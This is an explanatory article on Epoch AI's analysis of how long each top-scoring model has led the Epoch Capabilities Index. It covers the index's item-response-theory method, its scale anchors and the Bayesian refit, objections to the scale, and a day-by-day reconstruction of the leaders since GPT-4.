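# How long the top AI model keeps its lead: Epoch AI's seven-week finding

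## What did Epoch AI find, and what is the index behind it?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a language model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates it from results on more than 50 tests, which puts models from different companies and years on one scale. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch, used the index to work out how long each top-scoring model had kept its lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. No model since has led for 100 days, and the typical lead has lasted about seven weeks.

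Epoch AI counts a model's lead from the day it comes out to the day a higher-scoring model comes out. GPT-4 had the longest lead, from its release by OpenAI on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. That was about 3.6 times as long as the second-longest lead, the 98 days that OpenAI's o1 held from 17 December 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84, and GPT-5, in fifth place, for 61. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4 up to June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was seven weeks, so half of these leads were shorter than that and half longer. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was still ahead when the data ended.

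Jaeho Lee published the analysis, *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*, on 2 July 2026, according to Lee's author page at Epoch AI. It is a "Data Insight", Epoch's name for a chart with a few paragraphs of findings, method and limitations. Epoch announced it six days later in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The AI news site The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4. That count is correct only if it includes the change that put Claude 3 Opus on top. The lead also does not always pass between companies. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, lost first place to the company's own o1. According to the article, the chart could show how long rival labs needed to match GPT-4, an outlier when it came out, or it could show that competition has since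 become much fiercer, with faster but individually smaller improvements. Both could be true, and a count of days cannot show how much each contributed.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Lee needed a measure that could rank a model from 2023 against one from 2026, which is harder to find than it sounds.

The usual tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Three mathematics benchmarks show the difficulty of comparing models this way. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for a demanding American high-school competition. FrontierMath contains much harder problems, many at university level and beyond. The table gives scores that Epoch AI published alongside an early version of the index. A dash means that Epoch listed no score for that model on that benchmark.

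| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

("High" refers to a setting that lets the model reason at greater length before it answers.)

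GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K when it came out, so later models could improve on it by at most eight points, however much better they were. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OTIS Mock AIME was more informative for a while, but it too was nearly saturated by August 2025.

A benchmark can also be too hard to compare models. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 scored 1% and Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, scored 3%. The competition problems were too hard for both models, so that gap means very little. GPT-4 did better on GSM8K, with 92% to the small model's 82%, and the early version of the index put it about ten points ahead. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short article for general readers, explains that a benchmark can only compare models that are "in the middle", neither too weak nor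 too strong for it. Models improve so quickly that they do not stay in that range for long.

Epoch estimates that a benchmark lasts one to three years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts were more resistant to saturation. Keeping the test data private made no such difference, which is a little surprising, since models could have trained on the public questions.

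A benchmark from GPT-4's time is too easy for the models of 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on one that still challenges them. Two models are also directly comparable only if somebody has run both on the same test. Often nobody has, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Epoch's article.

The solution is to link the benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which is evidence of how much harder the second test is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini link OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath in the same way. With enough overlaps, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every language model together, which puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. The technique comes from educational testing,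 where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. It also keeps old benchmarks useful, since GSM8K can't show which model leads in 2026 but still helps to place the weaker models on the scale.

Epoch has kept adding benchmarks and models to the index. The early version that supplied the scores in the table used 39 benchmarks and covered 147 models. By the time of Lee's analysis, the index used more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models, all released since the start of 2023.

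### How to read an ECI score

An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI scores. The raw output of the statistical model is a set of positions along a line with no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. Celsius originally worked in much the same way, with the freezing and boiling points of water as its fixed points, and on both scales 100 is not "twice as much" as 50. Epoch could have used 0 and 1 as its anchors without changing the ranking, and it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

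Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The scale is anchored so that 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of mid-2024, from GPT-5, the best of August 2025, which makes that gap a natural unit of comparison. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the end of Lee's data, scored about 161, which is 11 points above GPT-5, or a little more than half that gap. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar unit for their own version of the scale, which uses different numbers. They count in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" because many researchers have used both models and have a feel for the difference. By that measure, o1-mini was about half a jump better than GPT-4.

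Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It cautions that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", a measure estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a given rate of success.

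The same gap between two models can look large on one benchmark and modest on another. Epoch AI would expect a model at 140 on the index to score 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and a model at 150 to score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the expected scores are 39% and 59%. The two benchmarks are equally difficult overall, but scores on WeirdML rise more gradually, over a much wider range of capability. The index averages over such differences, which is a good part of its appeal as a way to decide which model leads.

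Like an IQ test, the ECI is meant to measure a broad ability that shows up across many kinds of task, so a model that excels in one narrow speciality can still get a low score. Like an Elo rating in chess, it has no maximum. Scores on each of its benchmarks stop at 100%, but Epoch can add harder benchmarks to measure stronger models.

In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra together at the top with 169. That is 19 points above GPT-5, almost as large as the gap between the two anchors, and eight points above the model that was leading when Lee's data ended in June. By November the lead had changed again, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models in its title as the index's leaders. Comparisons across editions are approximate because Epoch recalculates all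 the scores when new results come in, and old ones can shift slightly.

### Who makes the index and who pays for it

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a successful 2022 paper on the computing power used in training led them to set up a permanent organisation. Epoch now keeps public databases on AI models, chips, data centres and investment. It also runs its own tests of new models and builds benchmarks, of which FrontierMath is the best known. Lee, who is also studying at Brown University, joined Epoch after working with the Forecasting Research Institute and Andon Labs. Before the GPT-4 analysis, Lee and Yafah Edelman had used the index in December 2025 to examine whether AI progress was accelerating.

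The ECI grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a joint project between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind paid for the research, and its models are among those the ECI ranks. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov of Epoch wrote the paper with Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Epoch identifies its partner as DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team. The paper studied the pace of progress, not which company was ahead. It used the common scale to measure how fast capabilities were rising, to estimate how much of the rise came from better algorithms, and to test whether a sudden acceleration would show up in the data. The ECI is a separate product. Epoch holds full rights over it and publishes the code.

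Most of Epoch's money comes from donations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists nearly $48 million in grants between June 2022 and October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and by far the largest donor. Almost half of that came in a single grant in October 2026, after Lee's analysis had appeared. Epoch has also worked under contract or in partnership with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, on projects ranging from building FrontierMath to evaluating particular models. It holds some AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch says that before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

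## How is the Epoch Capabilities Index calculated?

The index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It treats each answer as the result of two unknowns, the student's ability and the difficulty of the question (the "item"), and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that only strong students get right is probably hard, and a student who gets hard questions right is probably strong. Each estimate depends on the other, but with enough students and questions, only a narrow range of values fits all the answers.

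Epoch AI puts language models in place of the students and whole benchmarks in place of the questions. The original method uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used a model's average score over the whole benchmark, so MMLU, a test with about 16,000 questions, counts as a single item. They did this because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they wanted to include as wide a range of tasks as possible. This makes the weight of each benchmark somewhat arbitrary. For example, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its total weight without changing any of the questions.

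### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relationship between a model, a benchmark and a score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the result lies between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. *Capability* is the model's ECI, the number Epoch publishes. *Difficulty* describes the benchmark and is measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *Slope* also describes the benchmark, and determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On a graph the formula makes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

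The slope explains why, in Epoch AI's example, scores rise more gradually on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below the difficulty of both. On WeirdML, −5.4 × 0.08 is −0.43, and the formula turns that into an expected score of 39%. On ARC-AGI, −5.4 × 0.21 is −1.13, which comes to about 25%. (With the slope rounded to two decimals the answer is nearer 24%.)

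| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the halfway point, one extra ECI point adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI but only two on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models much better there. Among the strongest models, WeirdML separates them better. For models at 161 and 165, the formula gives 96% and 98% on ARC-AGI but 78% and 83% on WeirdML. The benchmarks' slopes and difficulties determine which one counts for more at each level, so Epoch doesn't have to decide this by hand. Epoch estimates the slopes and difficulties from the scores as well.

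### Comparing models that never took the same test

The formula also works backwards. Given a score and a slope, it yields the distance between the model and the benchmark:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

In an imaginary example, three models take two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and also scores 50%, so its capability equals the hard test's difficulty. Model B takes both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its capability is 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty, because ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 is 13.9, and by the same arithmetic it is 13.9 points below the hard test's difficulty. So C is about 28 points ahead of A, although the two have no test in common.

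The estimated gap between A and C depends on the scores of model B, which links them. If B had scored 75% on the easy test instead of 80%, the gap would have been about 25 points. Real fits must also estimate the slopes, which requires several models per benchmark, and they use many links at once so that one odd score matters less.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations and around seven scores per model. To see how much their results depended on particular benchmarks, they dropped some at random and refitted the rest, 100 times. The estimated pace of progress at the frontier hardly changed. Its median was 0.54 of their capability units per year, against 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95% of the runs gave between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the long-run trend is stable, but weaker evidence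 about which of two close models is ahead, since the trend can stay much the same even when closely ranked models change places.

### Which scores go into the index

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options will get about 25%, so Epoch AI normalises scores to account for guessing before it applies the formula. The usual correction subtracts the guessing score from the raw score, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing score. A raw score of 62.5% on a four-option test, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes 50%. Epoch AI says it leaves out benchmarks that report chess-style ratings because the formula needs a score between 0 and 1.

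Many models have several reasoning settings. When Ho and colleagues found several results for the same model on the same benchmark, they kept the highest. The index gives each model one score. In Epoch AI's table for the July 2026 analysis, GPT-5.5 has 158.63 at both its lowest and its highest listed effort, and GPT-5 has 150.00 at both medium and high. An ECI score therefore describes a model's best performance, which may require a slower and more expensive setting than most customers use.

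To get an index score, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks. The *Rosetta Stone* paper accepted any four, whatever the scores, but Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of a model's position, for the same reason that ARC-AGI barely separates a model at 161 from one at 165. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

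The scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. For the paper, Epoch itself ran FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and the coding test SWE-bench Verified, with a consistent set-up. In results from the other sources, the prompts and the software around the model can vary. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch acknowledges this problem and reduces the bias by including its own runs and independent leaderboard results, which appear regardless of outcome. Some bias remains, particularly for a new model whose first scores come mostly from the company that made it.

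The index doesn't include models from before 2023. Epoch explained in the comments under its launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that it had too few results for them and that noisy estimates could be misleading.

### The method behind the July 2026 figures

Lee counted leaders using point estimates, which give one best value for each model. The method goes back to Ho and colleagues, who fitted the formula by least squares. A computer guesses every capability, difficulty and slope, calculates the scores that those values imply, and compares them with the real scores. It then adjusts the values until it can no longer reduce the sum of the squared differences. The researchers added a mild penalty for extreme values (regularisation), which helps to stop an estimate from growing without limit when, say, a model has nearly perfect scores on everything.

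Even a perfect fit leaves the scale's zero and unit undetermined. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves every predicted score the same. The paper fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

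The published index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as its fixed points instead. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper converts to an ECI of 125, close to the 126 that Epoch AI gave it in a later fit with more data.

Because the fit covers all the data at once, a recalculation can change models' scores and even which model leads. Between the July table and that later one, Meta's Muse Spark fell from 154.57 to 152.56. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 161.00 to 162.48 and passed the July leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, which rose by less than half a point.

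The intervals around the July scores are harder to interpret. In the paper, Ho and colleagues made error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%. A short bar means that even a small change in the estimate makes the fit noticeably worse. But the 5% threshold is a convention, and the bar does not give a probability that the true value lies inside it. It is unclear whether Epoch AI used the same method in July. Its July table labels the interval columns only "CI", with no percentage.

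Those intervals are also lopsided. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, with an interval from 158.43 to 170.30, which extends about three times as far above the score as below it. Even GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition, has an interval from 147.33 to 156.34, so the July intervals must have included some uncertainty about the anchors' own positions. The intervals also extend further above the score for higher-scoring models, from 4.0 points for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 6.3 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. This pattern would be expected if the whole scale could stretch, raising the scores of all the strong models together.

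The later table fits this explanation. In it, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals but none for the two anchors, and the range for GPT-5.5 Pro narrows to 158.95 to 164.88. If the leading models shared much of the July uncertainty, it affected their order less than one would expect from the wide ranges. That in turn affects how many changes of leader exceed the measurement error.

### The Bayesian version of November 2026

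On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the single best fit with a Bayesian model. The new method uses the same S-curve but covers all the combinations of values that could plausibly have produced the scores, weighted by how plausible they are. A sampling program draws a set of these combinations, normally 4,000. Epoch publishes the average of an AI model's draws as its ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% credible interval. If the method's assumptions are right, the true value has a 90% probability of lying in that range.

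Epoch needs two sets of assumptions to do this. One is the likelihood, which describes how far real scores tend to scatter around the expected score. Epoch uses a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the space between 0 and 1, so the method never treats a score of 104% as possible. The typical scatter is

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

where each benchmark has its own level of noise. With a noise level of 0.1, scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by only 2 points around 99%. Least squares treated a miss of five points as equally serious anywhere on the curve. Under the new likelihood the same miss is much more surprising near the ends.

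The other set is the priors, the ranges that Epoch considers possible before it looks at any scores. For capability and difficulty, Epoch deliberately uses uninformative priors, which treat every value between −50 and 50 on the raw scale as equally likely. For comparison, the paper's raw scores for notable models, from a similar formula, ran from 1.40 to 2.65. Epoch gives the program no information about a model's release date, its developer or the computing power that went into it.

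The method estimates a typical slope and noise level across all the benchmarks, and relies on these values when a benchmark has few results. To set the zero and the unit of the raw scale, it requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. The paper used WinoGrande for this purpose.

Epoch then converts each draw to the ECI scale separately. Suppose one draw has scores of 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.6 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. Epoch stretches and shifts the draw so that the first two scores become 130 and 150, which makes the newer model's score 160. Another draw might have scores of 1.7, 2.7 and 3.1, and the newer model's score would then become 158. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are at 130 and 150 in every converted draw, so their intervals have no width.

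Any uncertainty about GPT-5 and the other anchor appears in the intervals of all the other models, which describe their position relative to those two. This is a sensible choice for a scale on which only differences have meaning, but a reader who sees GPT-5's "150" with no error bar could easily think Epoch knows its capability perfectly.

### Objections to the scale

The new likelihood uses a kind of beta distribution that cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, but real models do get perfect scores. Epoch AI therefore clips the data, recording 100% as 99.9% and 0% as 0.1%. On 17 November, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

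Under this formula, the strength of the evidence from a perfect score depends on the clip. On a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, a perfect score favours an expected score of 95% over one of 90%, and this evidence is about 16 times stronger if Epoch records the perfect score as 99.9% than if it records it as 99%. With the 99.9% clip, Epoch also records the same result for a perfect score on 40 questions as for one on 4,000, although the second is far better evidence.

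The choice would matter much less under least squares, since the two recorded values differ by less than one percentage point. The problem should be worst for the strongest models, which have most of the perfect scores. A likelihood based on the number of correct answers would avoid the problem, but Epoch would need question counts for every benchmark, and some benchmarks award partial credit.

A broader objection is that no single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that their assumption of one general ability is false, but that they chose it for simplicity and it still predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images,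 Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly what the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. If Epoch adds several hard coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding will rise, which could decide which model leads when scores are close. Epoch now publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which show where a model is strong, but the overall ranking still depends on the mix of benchmarks.

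Epoch AI intends the units to be equal along the whole scale, but whether they are is also disputed. The scores alone cannot establish this, because the size of a gap depends on the S-curve that Epoch chose. On that curve, the step from 50% to 73% is as long as the step from 73% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second step would be about two-thirds as long as the first.

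Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two performed similarly on data held back from the fit. This supports the general method, but it makes it harder to claim that the index's units are equal, because two scales with different spacing fit the same data about equally well.

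The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why a coding test and a set of visual puzzles should share a shape. If the shape changed gradually from the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, the scale could be stretched at the top and the scores would show little sign of it.

A fixed gain on the index corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. Either could be the more natural description of capability, and comparing the index with other measures doesn't settle which. The choice matters a great deal for judging whether progress is accelerating.

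This objection applies less to Lee's count, because the count depends on which model scores higher, not by how much. Stretching the finished scale would change the margins between leaders but not their order. Using a different curve in the fit could still reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

Epoch AI accepts that developers can inflate scores by tuning their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leader than they are.

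Ho and colleagues tested whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They compared two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine on which a major developer had publicly reported a result and ten on which none had. Tuning should make models look stronger on the first group. Models did look stronger there, by 0.12 units on average, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

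With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A difference of 0.12 units is about three ECI points, which is more than most of the margins by which one leader has overtaken another. Tuning would change the order of the models only if some developers gained more from it than others.

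## How were the leaders and their time at the top counted?

Lee started with GPT-4 and went through the models in order of release. A model became the leader if it scored higher than every model before it, and it led until a model that outscored it was released.

GPT-4 scored 125.82. Three later models scored lower, so they did not affect the count: OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 (121.73), Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 (119.36), and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, on 26 February 2024 (120.85). Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead on 29 February with 126.86, and later models had to beat that score to take the lead.

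Under this rule, only a release can end a lead, even if the leader is no longer on sale. An update counts as a new model if it has its own score. A model can outscore a past leader and still never lead if a higher-scoring model comes out first. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days with a score of 153.43. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 155.07 but never led, because GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 155.85 two weeks earlier.

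All the scores come from the July 2026 fit. Epoch AI describes the result as a retrospective view, which ignores any changes in a model's estimated score since its release. The early changes of leader happened before Epoch launched the index, so nobody could have followed them on it at the time.

The index has no scores for models from before 2023, so an earlier model may have led for even longer than GPT-4. Epoch thinks this is unlikely, based on provisional scores that it considers very uncertain.

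### The full sequence

Epoch AI lists only the six longest leads, from GPT-4's down to o3-pro's 58 days. The others have to be worked out from the data table it published with the chart. Applying Lee's rule to that table gives the following sequence.

| | Model | Released | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.82 | 352 |
| 1 | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.86 | 40 |
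| 2 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 127.57 | 34 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.78 | 38 |
| 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 84 |
| 5 | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.56 | 96 |
| 6 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.74 | 98 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.92 | 22 |
| 8 | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.10 | 55 |
| 9 | o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.04 | 58 |
| 10 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
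| 11 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 42 |
| 12 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 23 |
| 13 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 56 |
| 14 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 28 |
| 15 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 49 |
| 16 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | unfinished |

The reconstruction matches all six of Epoch's figures to the day, so it almost certainly uses the same dates and scores that Lee used. The 15 finished leads after GPT-4 have a median of 49 days, or exactly seven weeks, which is the length of GPT-5.4 Pro's lead. The next shorter lead is 42 days and the next longer is 55, so adding or removing one lead would move the median by no more than four days.

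Long leads cover more days than short ones, so a typical day falls within a lead somewhat longer than the median. The five longest of these 15 leads account for half of the 784 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro. On an average day in that period, the top model was partway through a lead that lasted 63 days.

### Sixteen successors or seventeen?

Epoch AI's data table lists 16 leaders after GPT-4, not the 17 in Lee's text. It also shows 16 changes of leader, not the 17 that The Decoder reported.

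The simplest explanation is that the 17 includes GPT-4. The sequence contains 17 leaders in all, and someone counting them on the chart could easily describe the total as the number of models since GPT-4.

Same-day releases could also add to the count. On six dates, two models came out that both beat the old leader:

| Date | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.56 | o1-preview, 135.85 |
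| 16 April 2025 | o3, 147.10 | o4-mini, 146.53 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.72 | GPT-5.2, 153.75 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.85 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.55 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.91 | GPT-5.4, 156.22 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.29 | GPT-5.5, 158.63 |

The dates don't include times, so when two models share a date, the natural choice is to count only the higher-scoring one. If the six lower-scoring models also counted, each as a leader for zero days, GPT-4 would have 22 successors and the median would drop to 38 days, too short to describe as about seven weeks. Epoch AI's later list of record-setting reasoning models includes o1-mini and o3 but not o1-preview or o4-mini, so in that list, at least, it kept only the better model of each pair.

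The February 2026 pair is the only pair from two different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Perhaps Lee treated it differently and counted Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader for part of a day. That would bring the count to 17, with a median lead of 45.5 days.

Claude Fable 5 is another candidate. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and that month ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Epoch had ranked it first with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.29 points. Epoch AI announced on 8 July that it had added seven benchmarks to the index, and a refit with new data can easily reverse a gap that small. A count based on the June scores would have included Fable 5 as the seventeenth successor. But Lee calls GPT-5.5 Pro the current leader, which fits only the July scores.

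Epoch published nothing with the analysis that settles the matter. A miscount seems most likely, and the published scores support a count of 16. The median is about seven weeks either way, since adding Fable 5 would only lower it from 49 days to 48.

### Which day counts as the release?

A model can have several plausible release dates. It may appear in a chatbot before developers can build on it, or the company may announce it months before anyone can use it. Epoch's table has one column for each version's release date and another for the publication date. The six longest leads match the version release dates.

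For Claude 3 Opus, the version date of 29 February 2024 matches the number in the model's technical name, claude-3-opus-20240229. Anthropic released the model on 4 March, which is also the publication date in the table. Using that date would make a trivial difference, lengthening GPT-4's lead to 356 days and shortening Claude 3 Opus's to 36.

The dates matter more for o1. By Lee's count it led for 98 days, just short of 100, so Epoch AI could report that no later model had led for a three-digit number of days. The version of o1 in the table dates from 17 December 2024, but the publication date is 5 December. Counting from 5 December gives o1 a lead of 110 days and cuts o1-mini's from 96 to 84.

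The end of o1's lead is uncertain too. Google DeepMind released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the July table dates a preview version to 31 March. Lee's figure of 98 days implies that the lead ended on 25 March, but Epoch AI's later list of record-setters dates the model to 31 March, which would give o1 104 days.

Version dates are the better choice because they tie each score to a model that people could use. Using publication dates throughout would create worse problems. A publication date often belongs to a whole family of models, so the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.71, would count as a model from February 2024. The publication date for o3 is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, nearly four months before the release. If announcement dates counted, o3 would have led for 172 days until o3-pro came out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro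 would never have led. But o3's score belongs to the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, and the December model might not have matched it.

A related choice is whether to count o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro as separate models. OpenAI describes its "Pro" models as versions that use more computing power to think for longer. Counted together, o3 and o3-pro led for 113 days, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led for 103. Both leads would contradict the claim that no later lead reached 100 days. Lee counts the versions separately, which is consistent with the rest of the index, where each has its own score, but a customer might reasonably see each pair as one model with an expensive option.

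The table below shows how these choices affect the leads after GPT-4. Each row gives the result of changing one choice and keeping the rest of Lee's count the same.

| Change to the count | Median of finished leads (days) | Longest lead (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 98 |
| Date Claude 3 Opus to 4 March 2024 | 49 | 98 |
| Date o1 to 5 December 2024 | 49 | 110 |
| Date Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 | 49 | 104 |
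| Merge o3-pro with o3 and GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5 | 49 | 113 |
| Place Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5.5 Pro | 48 | 98 |
| Count both models of every same-day pair | 38 | 98 |

The median changes very little from rule to rule, except under the rather artificial one that counts leads of zero days. The 100-day claim depends much more on which rule is used. In every row, GPT-4's lead is more than three times as long as the longest later lead, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

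### The unfinished lead

The newest model with a score in the July table is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 54 days by then. Leaving this lead out of the median is reasonable because its final length was still unknown. But leaving out unfinished leads can bias a median downwards, because long leads are more likely to still be running when the data end.

Leaving out GPT-5.5 Pro's unfinished lead could bias the median only slightly. On the July scores, that lead would last at least 54 days, and eight of the 15 finished leads were shorter than that. Including it would give a median of about 52 days, however long it eventually lasted.

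This lead may have lasted less than 54 days. Epoch's later table puts Claude Fable 5 ahead, and on those scores the lead ended after 47 days, when Fable 5 was released. Newer models have since passed both. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 11 November, Epoch AI had recorded a new high of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

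### Models without a score

A model can lead only if it has an ECI score, and several strong models have none. The most important of these is the first GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. The July table lists three versions of it, all without a score. If it was better than GPT-4, then GPT-4's lead really ended after 237 days.

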